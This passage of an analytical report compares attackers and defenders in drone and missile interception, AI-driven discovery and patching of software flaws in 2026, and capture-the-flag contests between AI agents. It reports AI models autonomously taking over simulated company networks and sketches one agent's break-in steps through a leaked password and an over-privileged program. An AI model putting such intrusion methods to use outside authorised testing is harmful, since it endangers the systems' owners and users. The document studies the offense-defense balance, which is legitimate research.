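The model also assumes a single volley. A defender with time to see which interceptors missed can fire again at only the surviving missiles. Against a hundred missiles, the first hundred interceptors leave about 20, another 20 leave four, and two or three more leave two, of which one hits. That takes about 123 interceptors instead of 243, so a defender needs far fewer interceptors against slow targets, which leave time to fire again, than against fast ones. On the other hand, the model treats each miss as independent. If a missile's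 decoys fool one interceptor's sensor, they will probably fool the next one too.

Other salvo models are more favorable to defenders. Davis (2025) applies Hughes's salvo equations, a standard tool of naval analysis, to cheap drones. These equations subtract the number of missiles the defense can stop from the number that would otherwise hit, so a defender who can stop more than the attacker fires takes no hits, however large both arsenals become. Real defenses let more through than these equations predict. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes American and allied interception rates in the 2026 war with Iran as high but not perfect, and some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases.

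### Why interceptors do not form a wall

Missile defense probably never reaches saturation, one of the four conditions for OD-scaling. The defender would have to fill the air around the ship with so many interceptors that they would stop every missile, whatever path it took. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this would work even with unlimited interceptors, because interceptors packed that densely would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also carry and launch only a limited number.

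Defensive drones might do better. They can hover, so the defender can position them before the attack arrives. They can coordinate, so two don't chase the same target while another slips past. And one drone might fight several attackers in turn, so the defender would not need one for each. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that growing swarms will first favor the attacker and later the defender.

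Much depends on whether a defensive drone survives intercepting its target. If it doesn't, an attacker can open a gap in the defense by sending two drones through the same area. Most Ukrainian interceptor drones destroy themselves by ramming the target or exploding beside it, as Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) describes.

Lasers avoid this problem. In November 2026 a Ukrainian laser shot down a jet-powered Russian drone, according to Militarnyi's *Private Air Defense Shoots Down Jet-Powered Geran Drone Using Ukrainian Laser* (2026). But a laser has to hold its beam on one target at a time, and one kill is little evidence of how it would cope with hundreds of drones. A single jamming transmitter, by contrast, can disrupt every drone within range that depends on a radio link. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*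 (Safronov, 2026) reports that Ukraine has set up a large jamming system in Kyiv against remotely controlled drones.

### Interception rates and numbers in wartime

In Ukraine, the share of drones intercepted has been a poor measure of how many get through. Since the summer of 2026, Russia has launched thousands of jet-powered versions of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on its target. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky reported that Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September, which left about 1,230 not intercepted.

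In October the interception rate for jet drones rose to 66%, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Ukraine destroyed 89% of the conventional Shaheds, and 4,859 of the 6,473 drones of both kinds. These figures imply that Russia launched about 3,900 jet drones and that about 1,300 of them evaded interception, slightly more than in September.

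In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine stopped 871 of 1,126 Russian jet drones, or 77%, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The other 255 got through, a rate of about 1,100 a month. The interception rate had risen by 22 percentage points since September, but the number of jet drones getting through had fallen by only about a tenth, because Russia was launching so many more.

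The salvo model may even underestimate how many weapons get through, because it holds P constant as the attack grows. Ukrainian officials say that attack intensity, bad weather and missile shortages affect how well their defenses perform, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. If large attacks lower the interception rate, the number of weapons getting through grows faster than the number launched.

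Iran's heavy attacks on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the same year allow a comparison between a few expensive weapons and many cheap ones. By 10 March 2026, the UAE had detected 262 ballistic missiles, of which two struck its territory and 19 fell into the sea. It had also detected 1,475 drones and intercepted 94% of them, but the other 90 came down inside the country, according to Defence Ministry totals in Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026). Drones therefore made up 90 of the 92 weapons that reached land, though they did not necessarily do most of the damage, since a ballistic missile usually carries a much larger warhead.

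All these figures come from the defending governments, which have reasons to report high interception rates during a war. The Ukrainian trend is still informative, because if the rates are inflated, even more drones were getting through than reported.

### Running out of interceptors

The salvo model gives the defender a full stock of interceptors. In both recent wars with Iran, the United States used them much faster than factories could replace them. Iran launched around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days in June 2025. The United States reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which cost about $15 million each, and about 80 of the ship-launched SM-3. It had received only 534 THAAD interceptors for its main stock in total, and budget documents showed no further deliveries until April 2027, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. (CSIS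 is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

The war that began in February 2026 used up far more interceptors. CSIS estimates that the American stock of Patriot interceptors, the main defense against shorter-range ballistic missiles, fell from 2,330 to around 800 by late July, and that the THAAD stock fell by at least 38% (KIRO 7, *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*). By contrast, CNN's sources said that nearly 80% of the THAAD interceptors and about half of the Patriots were gone (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026, *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*).

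Estimates differ on which stock was worse off, but replacing either will take years. The United States received 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026 and used more than 1,000 against Iran, according to CSIS figures in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). An interceptor funded today takes three or four years to arrive, and sometimes five, according to Mark Cancian of CSIS, quoted in Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

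Cancian says that in a shortage, American forces might fire two interceptors at each incoming missile instead of three, and expects this to raise the chance of a missile getting through only a little. In the salvo model with P at 0.8, that chance rises from 0.8% to 4%. Against a hundred missiles, the expected number of hits rises from 0.4 to 2.

Decoys can have the same effect without any shortage. They make up roughly a third of Russia's mass drone attacks, according to Military Times. If 100 real weapons arrive with 50 decoys that the defender can't tell from the real ones, 300 interceptors allow two shots at each object instead of three.

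On 1 August 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with 27 ballistic missiles, and Ukraine shot down one. Zelensky said Ukraine had no Patriot interceptors left, according to NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). By November, deliveries averaged about 12 a month, while Zelensky put the need at around 150, according to Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph* (2026). Ukraine had a system that could stop ballistic missiles and crews who knew how to use it, but very few interceptors.

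### Unit cost and scale

People often attribute the attacker's advantage to cheaper weapons, which do put defenders at a disadvantage, but offensive scaling is a different problem. Military Times calculates that a defender who fires a Patriot interceptor at a Shahed spends about 85 times as much as the attacker, because the interceptor costs over $3 million and the drone costs Russia as little as $35,000. Unit cost determines how many interceptors a defender can buy for each attacking drone, but offensive scaling occurs even if that ratio never changes.

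Ukraine's new interceptor drones make it possible to separate the two effects. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and have an average success rate of over 60%. Suppose both sides spend the same amount. The attacker buys $35,000 drones with Q at 0.5, and the defender buys either $5,000 interceptor drones with P at 0.6 or $3 million missiles with P at 0.8. The defender has fewer missiles than there are attacking drones, so it fires each missile at a different drone.

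| Spending on each side | Attacking drones | Expected hits against $3 million missiles | Expected hits against $5,000 interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million | 100 | 50 | 0.08 |
| $35 million | 1,000 | 496 | 0.8 |
| $350 million | 10,000 | 4,954 | 8 |

The cheap interceptors reduce the number of hits about 600-fold at every level of spending, because the defender can send seven after each attacking drone. But hits grow tenfold whenever both budgets grow tenfold. A defender with a large cost advantage can be safe for a long time, but if both budgets keep growing, the defender needs a growing advantage to stay safe.

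Defenders do worse in practice than in the table because they have to find each target and bring an interceptor close to it. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, each kill would have cost roughly $13,000 to $21,000, still less than the price of a Shahed. But some of the Russian drones destroyed were cheaper types.

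The number of interceptors also grew quickly. Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in May that these drones' interception rate had doubled in four months even though Russia's monthly launches had risen by 35%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026). Ukraine was adding a cheap weapon that had barely existed a few years earlier, not merely growing in step with Russia, so this is not a counterexample to offensive scaling.

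Russia then began using jet drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen in June, when Russia introduced about 350 of them, followed by 1,500 in July. Jet drones can reach 650 kilometers per hour, and a Ukrainian member of parliament said that interceptors to match them are feasible to design but hard to mass-produce cheaply (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026). Destroying one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, 2026). Ukraine's cost advantage therefore depends on having the right interceptor within reach of each drone.

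Even the cheapest interceptors can cost more than what they destroy. From 29 October to 4 November, Ukraine reported stopping 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones near the front line; only 722 (9%) got through. According to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), a Lancet may cost up to $68,000, but a basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May. Shooting down a $1,500 drone with a $3,000 interceptor may still be worthwhile if the drone would have destroyed a truck or killed its driver.

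### AI guidance on both sides

AI had changed missile and drone exchanges only modestly by mid-2026. Cheap airframes, jet engines and the supply of missiles had mattered more. In March the commander of a leading Ukrainian interceptor unit told Military Times that its pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes failed. In June the manufacturer SkyFall reported dozens of AI-assisted kills since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions in total, according to Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*.

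AI could have a larger effect by letting each operator handle more drones. SkyFall says that it can build 50,000 interceptors a month and that the main problem is a shortage of trained operators, according to UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*. Fedorov said that another company had automated 95% of the interception process, although a person still makes the final decision. If such systems work reliably, they would raise D, the number of interceptors Ukraine can use, even if factories built no more.

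Less is known about Russia's use of AI guidance. The jamming system in Kyiv targets drones that people steer remotely, so at least some of Russia's drones still depend on a radio link. A drone that could recognize its target and steer itself would be much harder to stop by jamming. If Russia used such drones, Ukraine would lose one of the few defenses that can stop many drones at once.

Neither side appears to have fielded large swarms of the kind Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind. The Cipher Brief distinguishes drones that merely arrive in large numbers from true swarms, which share information and adapt to changes around them. Russia's mass attacks look more like the first kind, so the war has not yet tested whether coordinated defensive drones could saturate the sky around a target.

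The salvo model gives a rough idea of what equally good AI guidance would do. Suppose it doubles the attacker's accuracy, raising Q from 0.5 to 1, and halves the interceptors' misses, raising P from 0.8 to 0.9. If a hundred missiles face a hundred interceptors, the two improvements cancel out and the expected number of hits stays at ten. If the defender has 200 interceptors, hits fall from two to one, because each missile faces two of the improved interceptors. But if the defender has only 50, hits rise from 30 to 55, because half the missiles face no interceptor.

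## AI discovery of software flaws in 2026 and the time it takes to fix them

AI changed the search for software flaws far more than it changed missile defense. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release to the public. It also announced Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use the model to repair their software before attackers got a similar one. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

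The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview as an attacker. The model solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges and, in three of ten attempts, completed a 32-step attack that took over a whole simulated company network, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended target.

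### Flaws found in 2026

Some of the best-documented figures are for Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, the older model, found its 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Fourteen were serious, which is almost a fifth of the number of serious Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then fixed the 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release and rated 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April from all methods of discovery, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

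Mozilla attributes its results to both better models and better ways of using them. Its engineers built a system in which a model could test each suspected flaw by running code, which filtered out most false alarms. They note that one flaw is rarely enough to take over a user's computer, because Firefox confines each website to a restricted process that an attacker must also escape. In the logs, the models repeatedly tried one kind of escape and failed, because Mozilla had removed that whole type of weakness in an earlier redesign.

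By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs, but Mythos Preview stood out because it could combine several minor flaws into one working attack.

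The result was much less dramatic for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the Mythos Preview analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team agreed with only one, which it rated low severity. Three others described behavior already mentioned in the documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Security expert Bruce Schneier denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

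Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so most of the easy flaws were gone before Mythos Preview started. But other flaws remained, and by late May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. By November the count for 2026 had reached 81, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, compared with 188 published in curl's whole history up to May. One model's nearly empty search was therefore a poor predictor of what other searchers would find. Serious flaws had become scarce, though, and as of late May the last one that curl rated high severity dated from October 2023.

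### One flaw from discovery to repair

The fix for the flaw that Mythos Preview found in curl was planned for release about seven weeks after the flaw was reported. Someone with access to the model ran the scan and sent Stenberg the results on 6 May. The security team spent several hours working out which of the five findings were real. For each real flaw, the team has to assess its severity, write a patch, identify which past versions it affects, write an advisory for users and keep the person who reported it informed. The fix then had to wait for the next version of curl, due in late June. The makers of products that contain curl then had to add the new version to their own updates, and their customers had to install those updates.

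| Step | How AI helps | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | It does most of the work | Getting access to a good model |
| Confirming it | It can write a test that triggers the flaw | Maintainers decide whether the flaw could harm anyone |
| Repairing it | It can propose a patch | Maintainers check the patch and often rewrite it |
| Testing the repair | It catches some mistakes in new code | The developer has to run the full set of tests |
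| Releasing it | Little | Release schedules and advance notice to users |
| Installing it | Little | Product makers and users have to update |

Confirming flaws took a lot of human work. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce what its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. They judged 94.2% of these to be real, according to Anthropic (2026), which calls human review the limiting step. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had by then begun sending thousands of unverified findings straight to maintainers who asked for them, through a service called OSS Scanner.

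curl signed up and received 45 reports in one email on 5 November. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the weakness it described. A confirmation rate of 11% looks inconsistent with Anthropic's 94.2%, but the two rates measure different things. The security firms ask whether a flaw is real, while curl's maintainers ask whether it could plausibly hurt a user, and they had recently raised their standard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in judgments of severity. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

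Repair and testing are also hard to speed up. According to Anthropic, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch each serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. Cloudflare let the model write some patches, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Some security teams now aim to install a fix within two hours of its announcement. Cloudflare objects that a team whose full test run takes a day can meet this target only by skipping the tests, which may let through worse bugs than the one being fixed.

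### How a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and the lines that changed suggest what was wrong. AI makes this comparison faster and lowers the skill it requires. A fix therefore protects people who update quickly but puts everyone else in more danger for a while, because attackers can use what they learn against anyone who hasn't installed it.

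Developers and researchers try to limit this danger by withholding details. Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for several months after it ships the fixes. Researchers customarily wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. But they can't hide the changed code, and attackers can use AI to search it for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the repair. Stenberg says an "army" of researchers does this immediately whenever curl announces new fixes.

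curl has now given up some of its secrecy. Since 26 October it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the first report, because its maintainers could no longer keep up and hoped that outsiders would help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

AI also changes Rescorla's old calculation about whether reporting a flaw does any good. Good models make attackers more likely to find the flaw anyway, which strengthens the case for reporting, but they also help attackers exploit fixes once they are published. In the earlier example, if AI doubles the harm from public exploitation and changes nothing else, the chance of rediscovery needed to justify reporting rises from two-thirds to 80%.

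### When discovery outpaces repair

To see what faster discovery does if repair does not keep up, suppose a collection of programs has 1,000 flaws, no new ones appear, and developers fix flaws in the order they find them.

| Flaws found per week | Flaws fixed per week | Most known flaws open at once | Weeks until all are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | almost none | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 800 | 50 |
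| 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 5 |

Once developers find flaws faster than they fix them, speeding up discovery further does not help them finish repairs sooner. It leaves more flaws known but unrepaired in the meantime, and attackers with the same model can probably find many of these. If AI makes both discovery and repair ten times as fast, the number of known but unrepaired flaws peaks at the same level, but the danger lasts five weeks instead of fifty (second and last rows). Equal AI capability would therefore help defenders a great deal if it sped up their repairs as much as it speeds up everyone's searching.

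It has not done so in open-source software. The late May figures come from Anthropic and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 | +638 |
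| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate overstates the problem in some ways. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and curl's experience suggests that many of those describe harmless bugs. The estimate also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and many of the reports are recent. But it excludes almost 33,000 more candidates that the models had found and Anthropic had not yet reported.

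The gap between discovery and repair was widening. The models added about 200 candidate flaws a week between late May and early September and about 1,500 a week between then and November, while patches rose only from about 21 a week to about 26. The timing is approximate because Anthropic updates its figures in large batches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of fixes, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's dashboard counts many patches that the ledger does not mark, but repair lags far behind discovery on either count.

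Organizations that control their own code can repair it much faster. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Anthropic's business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the weekly rate for the open-source flaws in the table. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own programs, while most open-source projects depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all day on them.

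### Rising or falling

Most open-source software in 2026 still seems to be on the rising part of the OD-scaling curve, where attackers gain.

One reason to think so is that, as of early November, Anthropic had marked 1,670 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger, or 23%, as duplicates. VulnCheck takes these to be flaws that someone else found first, though some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. If VulnCheck is right, other defenders had independently found roughly a fifth to a quarter of the flaws in the ledger. That is far more than the 5.7% a year in RAND's older study, but in the simple flaw model, defenders do not gain the advantage until each side has found half of the flaws. The estimate is rough because the flaws the models found are not a random sample and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first.

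The shortage of repairs is stronger evidence. In the version of the model that allows for delays, attackers keep gaining when both sides increase their effort equally, as long as users have installed no more than half of the fixes. Maintainers had released fixes for only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, so users could have installed fixes for at most that share.

The growth in the number of candidates is harder to interpret because Anthropic was also searching more widely. It had reported flaws in 281 projects by May and 680 by November. Searchers who were running out of flaws should find fewer over time. Anthropic's models were finding more, but the wider search could explain the increase. Rescorla's figures on older software had the same weakness.

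A single program that many people have searched for flaws is a better test, and curl is probably the best available. The number of confirmed flaws in curl rose during 2026, but their severity stayed low, and the maintainers rated nothing in November's 45 reports above low. Defenders may therefore be close to finding all of curl's serious flaws, even though minor ones keep turning up. But few programs have had as much attention as curl. Mozilla, which has far more staff, wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox.

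Developers also keep adding code, and any change can introduce a new flaw. curl's developers merge about 11 changes a day. Rewriting old programs in a safer language would prevent some mistakes, but Stenberg estimates that it would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

### The dispute over whether flaws will run out

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that defenders can find all the flaws and so "finally have a chance to win, decisively." He says attackers have had the advantage because browsers have a large attack surface and defenders lacked the tools to search all of it. Automated tools missed some subtle flaws that a skilled person could find. An attacker could spend months looking for one of these, while a defender would have had to find them all by the same costly method. Holley says AI can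 now find whatever a skilled person can, so this advantage should disappear.

The argument depends on later models not discovering kinds of flaw that today's models miss. Holley thinks they won't, because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, and because engineers design browsers in separate parts that people can understand. Holley concedes in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply faster than anyone finds them.

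Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests clients' defenses by attacking them, hopes to "drain the swamp" of flaws before attackers get a comparable model, according to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026). Anthropic expects important software to become much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

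Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the balance has already shifted to attackers. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the team's head, Sam Rubin, called the change a "generational shift" at a briefing in August. Rubin described an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than ten hours, which he estimated would once have taken at least ten days. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, had predicted that attackers would benefit disproportionately in the near term because organizations' patching routines were not built to handle so many flaws, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

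Palo Alto Networks profits from such warnings. Two weeks before the briefing, it announced that Unit 42 would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in customers' networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026). It also sells a service built on Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, which it advertises in its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks*. The optimists have interests too, since Anthropic sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws and Mozilla wants people to trust Firefox.

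The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Holley is predicting what will happen to a browser whose maker employs engineers to repair it, while Rubin is describing what an attacker can do now to a company that runs dozens of applications from different suppliers. Both can be right, because a supplier may find and fix every flaw in its latest version while many customers still run an old one.

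VulnCheck offers some evidence against an immediate surge in attacks. It traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found signs that attackers had exploited only two. But this count covers only flaws that defenders found and disclosed, not any that attackers found with their own models. Rubin's case is one of the few public examples of what attackers can do with such models, but it is also weak evidence about the overall balance between offense and defense, because it is a single case from a company that sells protection against these attacks.

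### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing deliberately departed from symmetric access. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview, and that the program gave important defenders an "asymmetric advantage". In the contest success function, this raises D and leaves A unchanged. The program later added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another program for verified security professionals in October and created three levels of access.

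The defenders' head start was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available by 18 May, less than six weeks after the launch. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both rose far above the earlier trend in AI hacking ability in AISI's tests, although the newest version of Mythos Preview did better. GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so criminals could not necessarily use its full abilities, and some of the defenders' advantage may have lasted longer than six weeks.

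Unit 42 dated the end of the head start to when it saw attacks. In April, it had expected attackers to have similar capabilities within a year. Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* predicted six months, then said events were moving faster. In August, Rubin said the first waves of attacks had arrived, about five months after the launch by Rubin's count. Rubin did not say which model the attacker in the ten-hour case had used, so the case does not prove that criminals had anything as capable as Mythos Preview.

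Six weeks is too short to repair much open-source software, and so is five months. By 22 May, just over six weeks into the program, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. After a partial head start, defenders can even end up facing more zero-days than before either side had the model. In the example with ten flaws, suppose each side starts by finding one, and early access to the model lets the defender find five. The attacker's expected zero-days fall from 0.9 to 0.5, but rise to 2.5 once the attacker has the same model and also finds five. The head start gives lasting protection only if defenders keep searching and find nearly all the flaws before attackers catch up.

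Defenders did not share the advantage equally either. Anthropic offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. He signed the contract, but weeks passed without access, and someone else eventually ran the scan. Most of the companies that could use the model immediately were large and already had security teams.

Giving defenders the model first also creates a collection of unrepaired flaws worth stealing. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that governments and criminals would want such a database. By November, Anthropic had told maintainers about only 13% of the candidate flaws its models had found, so anyone who stole the full list could have learned of thousands of real flaws before the maintainers did.

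## Equal AI agents attacking and defending the same machines

Mozilla, curl's maintainers and Anthropic's partners all looked for flaws without an attacker working against them, so their results can't settle how equally capable attackers and defenders fare against each other. A live contest between copies of one AI model comes closer to testing this. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such contests for *Cybersecurity AI*.

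### The 2025 contests

The contests followed the rules of Attack/Defense capture-the-flag, a game in which each team protects one computer while trying to break into the other team's. The flags are secret strings stored on each machine, and an attacker proves a break-in by copying one.

Each team had two AI agents, one attacking and one defending. All four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Both teams received identical Linux machines and had 15 minutes. Each defending agent had full administrator access to its own team's machine, while each attacking agent knew only the network address of the other team's machine.

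Hack The Box, the company that ran the platform, gave a team 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read and 200 for one that required full control of the machine. It also checked whether each machine's services still worked and twice during the match awarded up to 100 points for uptime, so a defender who switched everything off would lose points.

In one match, an attacking agent found a record of typed commands on a public file server, took a database password from it, and logged in with the same password. It then took full control through a program set to run with administrator rights. In another match, a defending agent noticed that a service on its machine was running in a debugging mode that would let outsiders run commands. The agent turned the mode off and restarted the service.

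The 23 matches gave 46 results, one for each team. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 cases (54.3%), and attacking agents gained access in 13 (28.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193). The share of flaws that the defending agents patched is unknown, because Hack The Box does not publish a list of the flaws on its machines.

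### What counts as a successful defense

A patch does not protect a machine if the attacker uses a different flaw or is already inside. In eight of the 13 break-ins, the defending agent had patched something at some point in the match. When patching, the defending agents also often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost uptime points.

Balassone and colleagues therefore recounted the defenders' successes, requiring full uptime as well as a patch. This removed the defenders' advantage. They succeeded in 23.9% of cases, which is not significantly different from the attackers' 28.3% (p = 0.81). When defenders also had to keep every intruder out, their success rate fell to 15.2% (p = 0.21).

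The match-by-match results allow other definitions too:

| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | | |
| Gained access to the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Copied an ordinary user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Copied the flag that required full control | 1 | 2.2% |
| **Defense** | | |
| Kept intruders out | 33 | 71.7% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Kept intruders out, with full uptime | 18 | 39.1% |
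| Patched at least one flaw, with full uptime | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did all three | 7 | 15.2% |

Depending on the row, defenders did more than twice as well as attackers or about half as well. The strictest count treats 11 machines as failures because the defending agent had not patched anything, even though they stayed up and nobody broke in. That standard is reasonable for a software company whose product will face attackers for years, but a hospital trying to get through the night needs to stay open and keep intruders out, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw.

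The headline comparison also compares two different tasks. A defender can patch one flaw while an attacker enters through another, and both count as successes. The defender's success would be the exact opposite of the attacker's only if it were scored by whether the defender kept intruders out.

### No significant difference is not equality

Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 cases are too few to establish that. When defenders must apply a patch and maintain full uptime, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 13.6-point advantage for defenders to a 22.3-point advantage for attackers. When defenders must also keep intruders out, attackers could be ahead by almost 30 points. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take roughly 600 independent results for each role. The researchers could not run more matches because Hack The Box closed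 the platform in June 2025.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) omits the qualification about uptime when it cites the contests as evidence that AI defenders "out-patch attackers", which is true only of the first count. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software used in the contests, and the 2025 paper recommends that defenders adopt that software.

### What a 15-minute match leaves out

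Each attacker had one target and each defender had one machine to protect, but criminals can attack many organizations. If an attacker had the same 28.3% chance of getting into each of ten machines, and the attempts were independent, it would get into at least one 96% of the time.

The defending agents could also change their machines immediately, without waiting for anyone to approve a patch, test it against other software or release it. Those steps took about seven weeks for the flaw Mythos Preview found in curl.

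The 15-minute time limit held attackers back. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither side captured a flag and both kept everything running. An attacker with more time can do much more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to take control of Zero Energy, AISI's newest simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

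Some omissions hurt the defenders instead. They started at the same time as the attackers, on a machine they had never seen, whereas a real security team may have had years to prepare. People also had to redirect agents on both sides during some matches, so the results don't reflect the model's ability alone.

### Whole networks with a live defender

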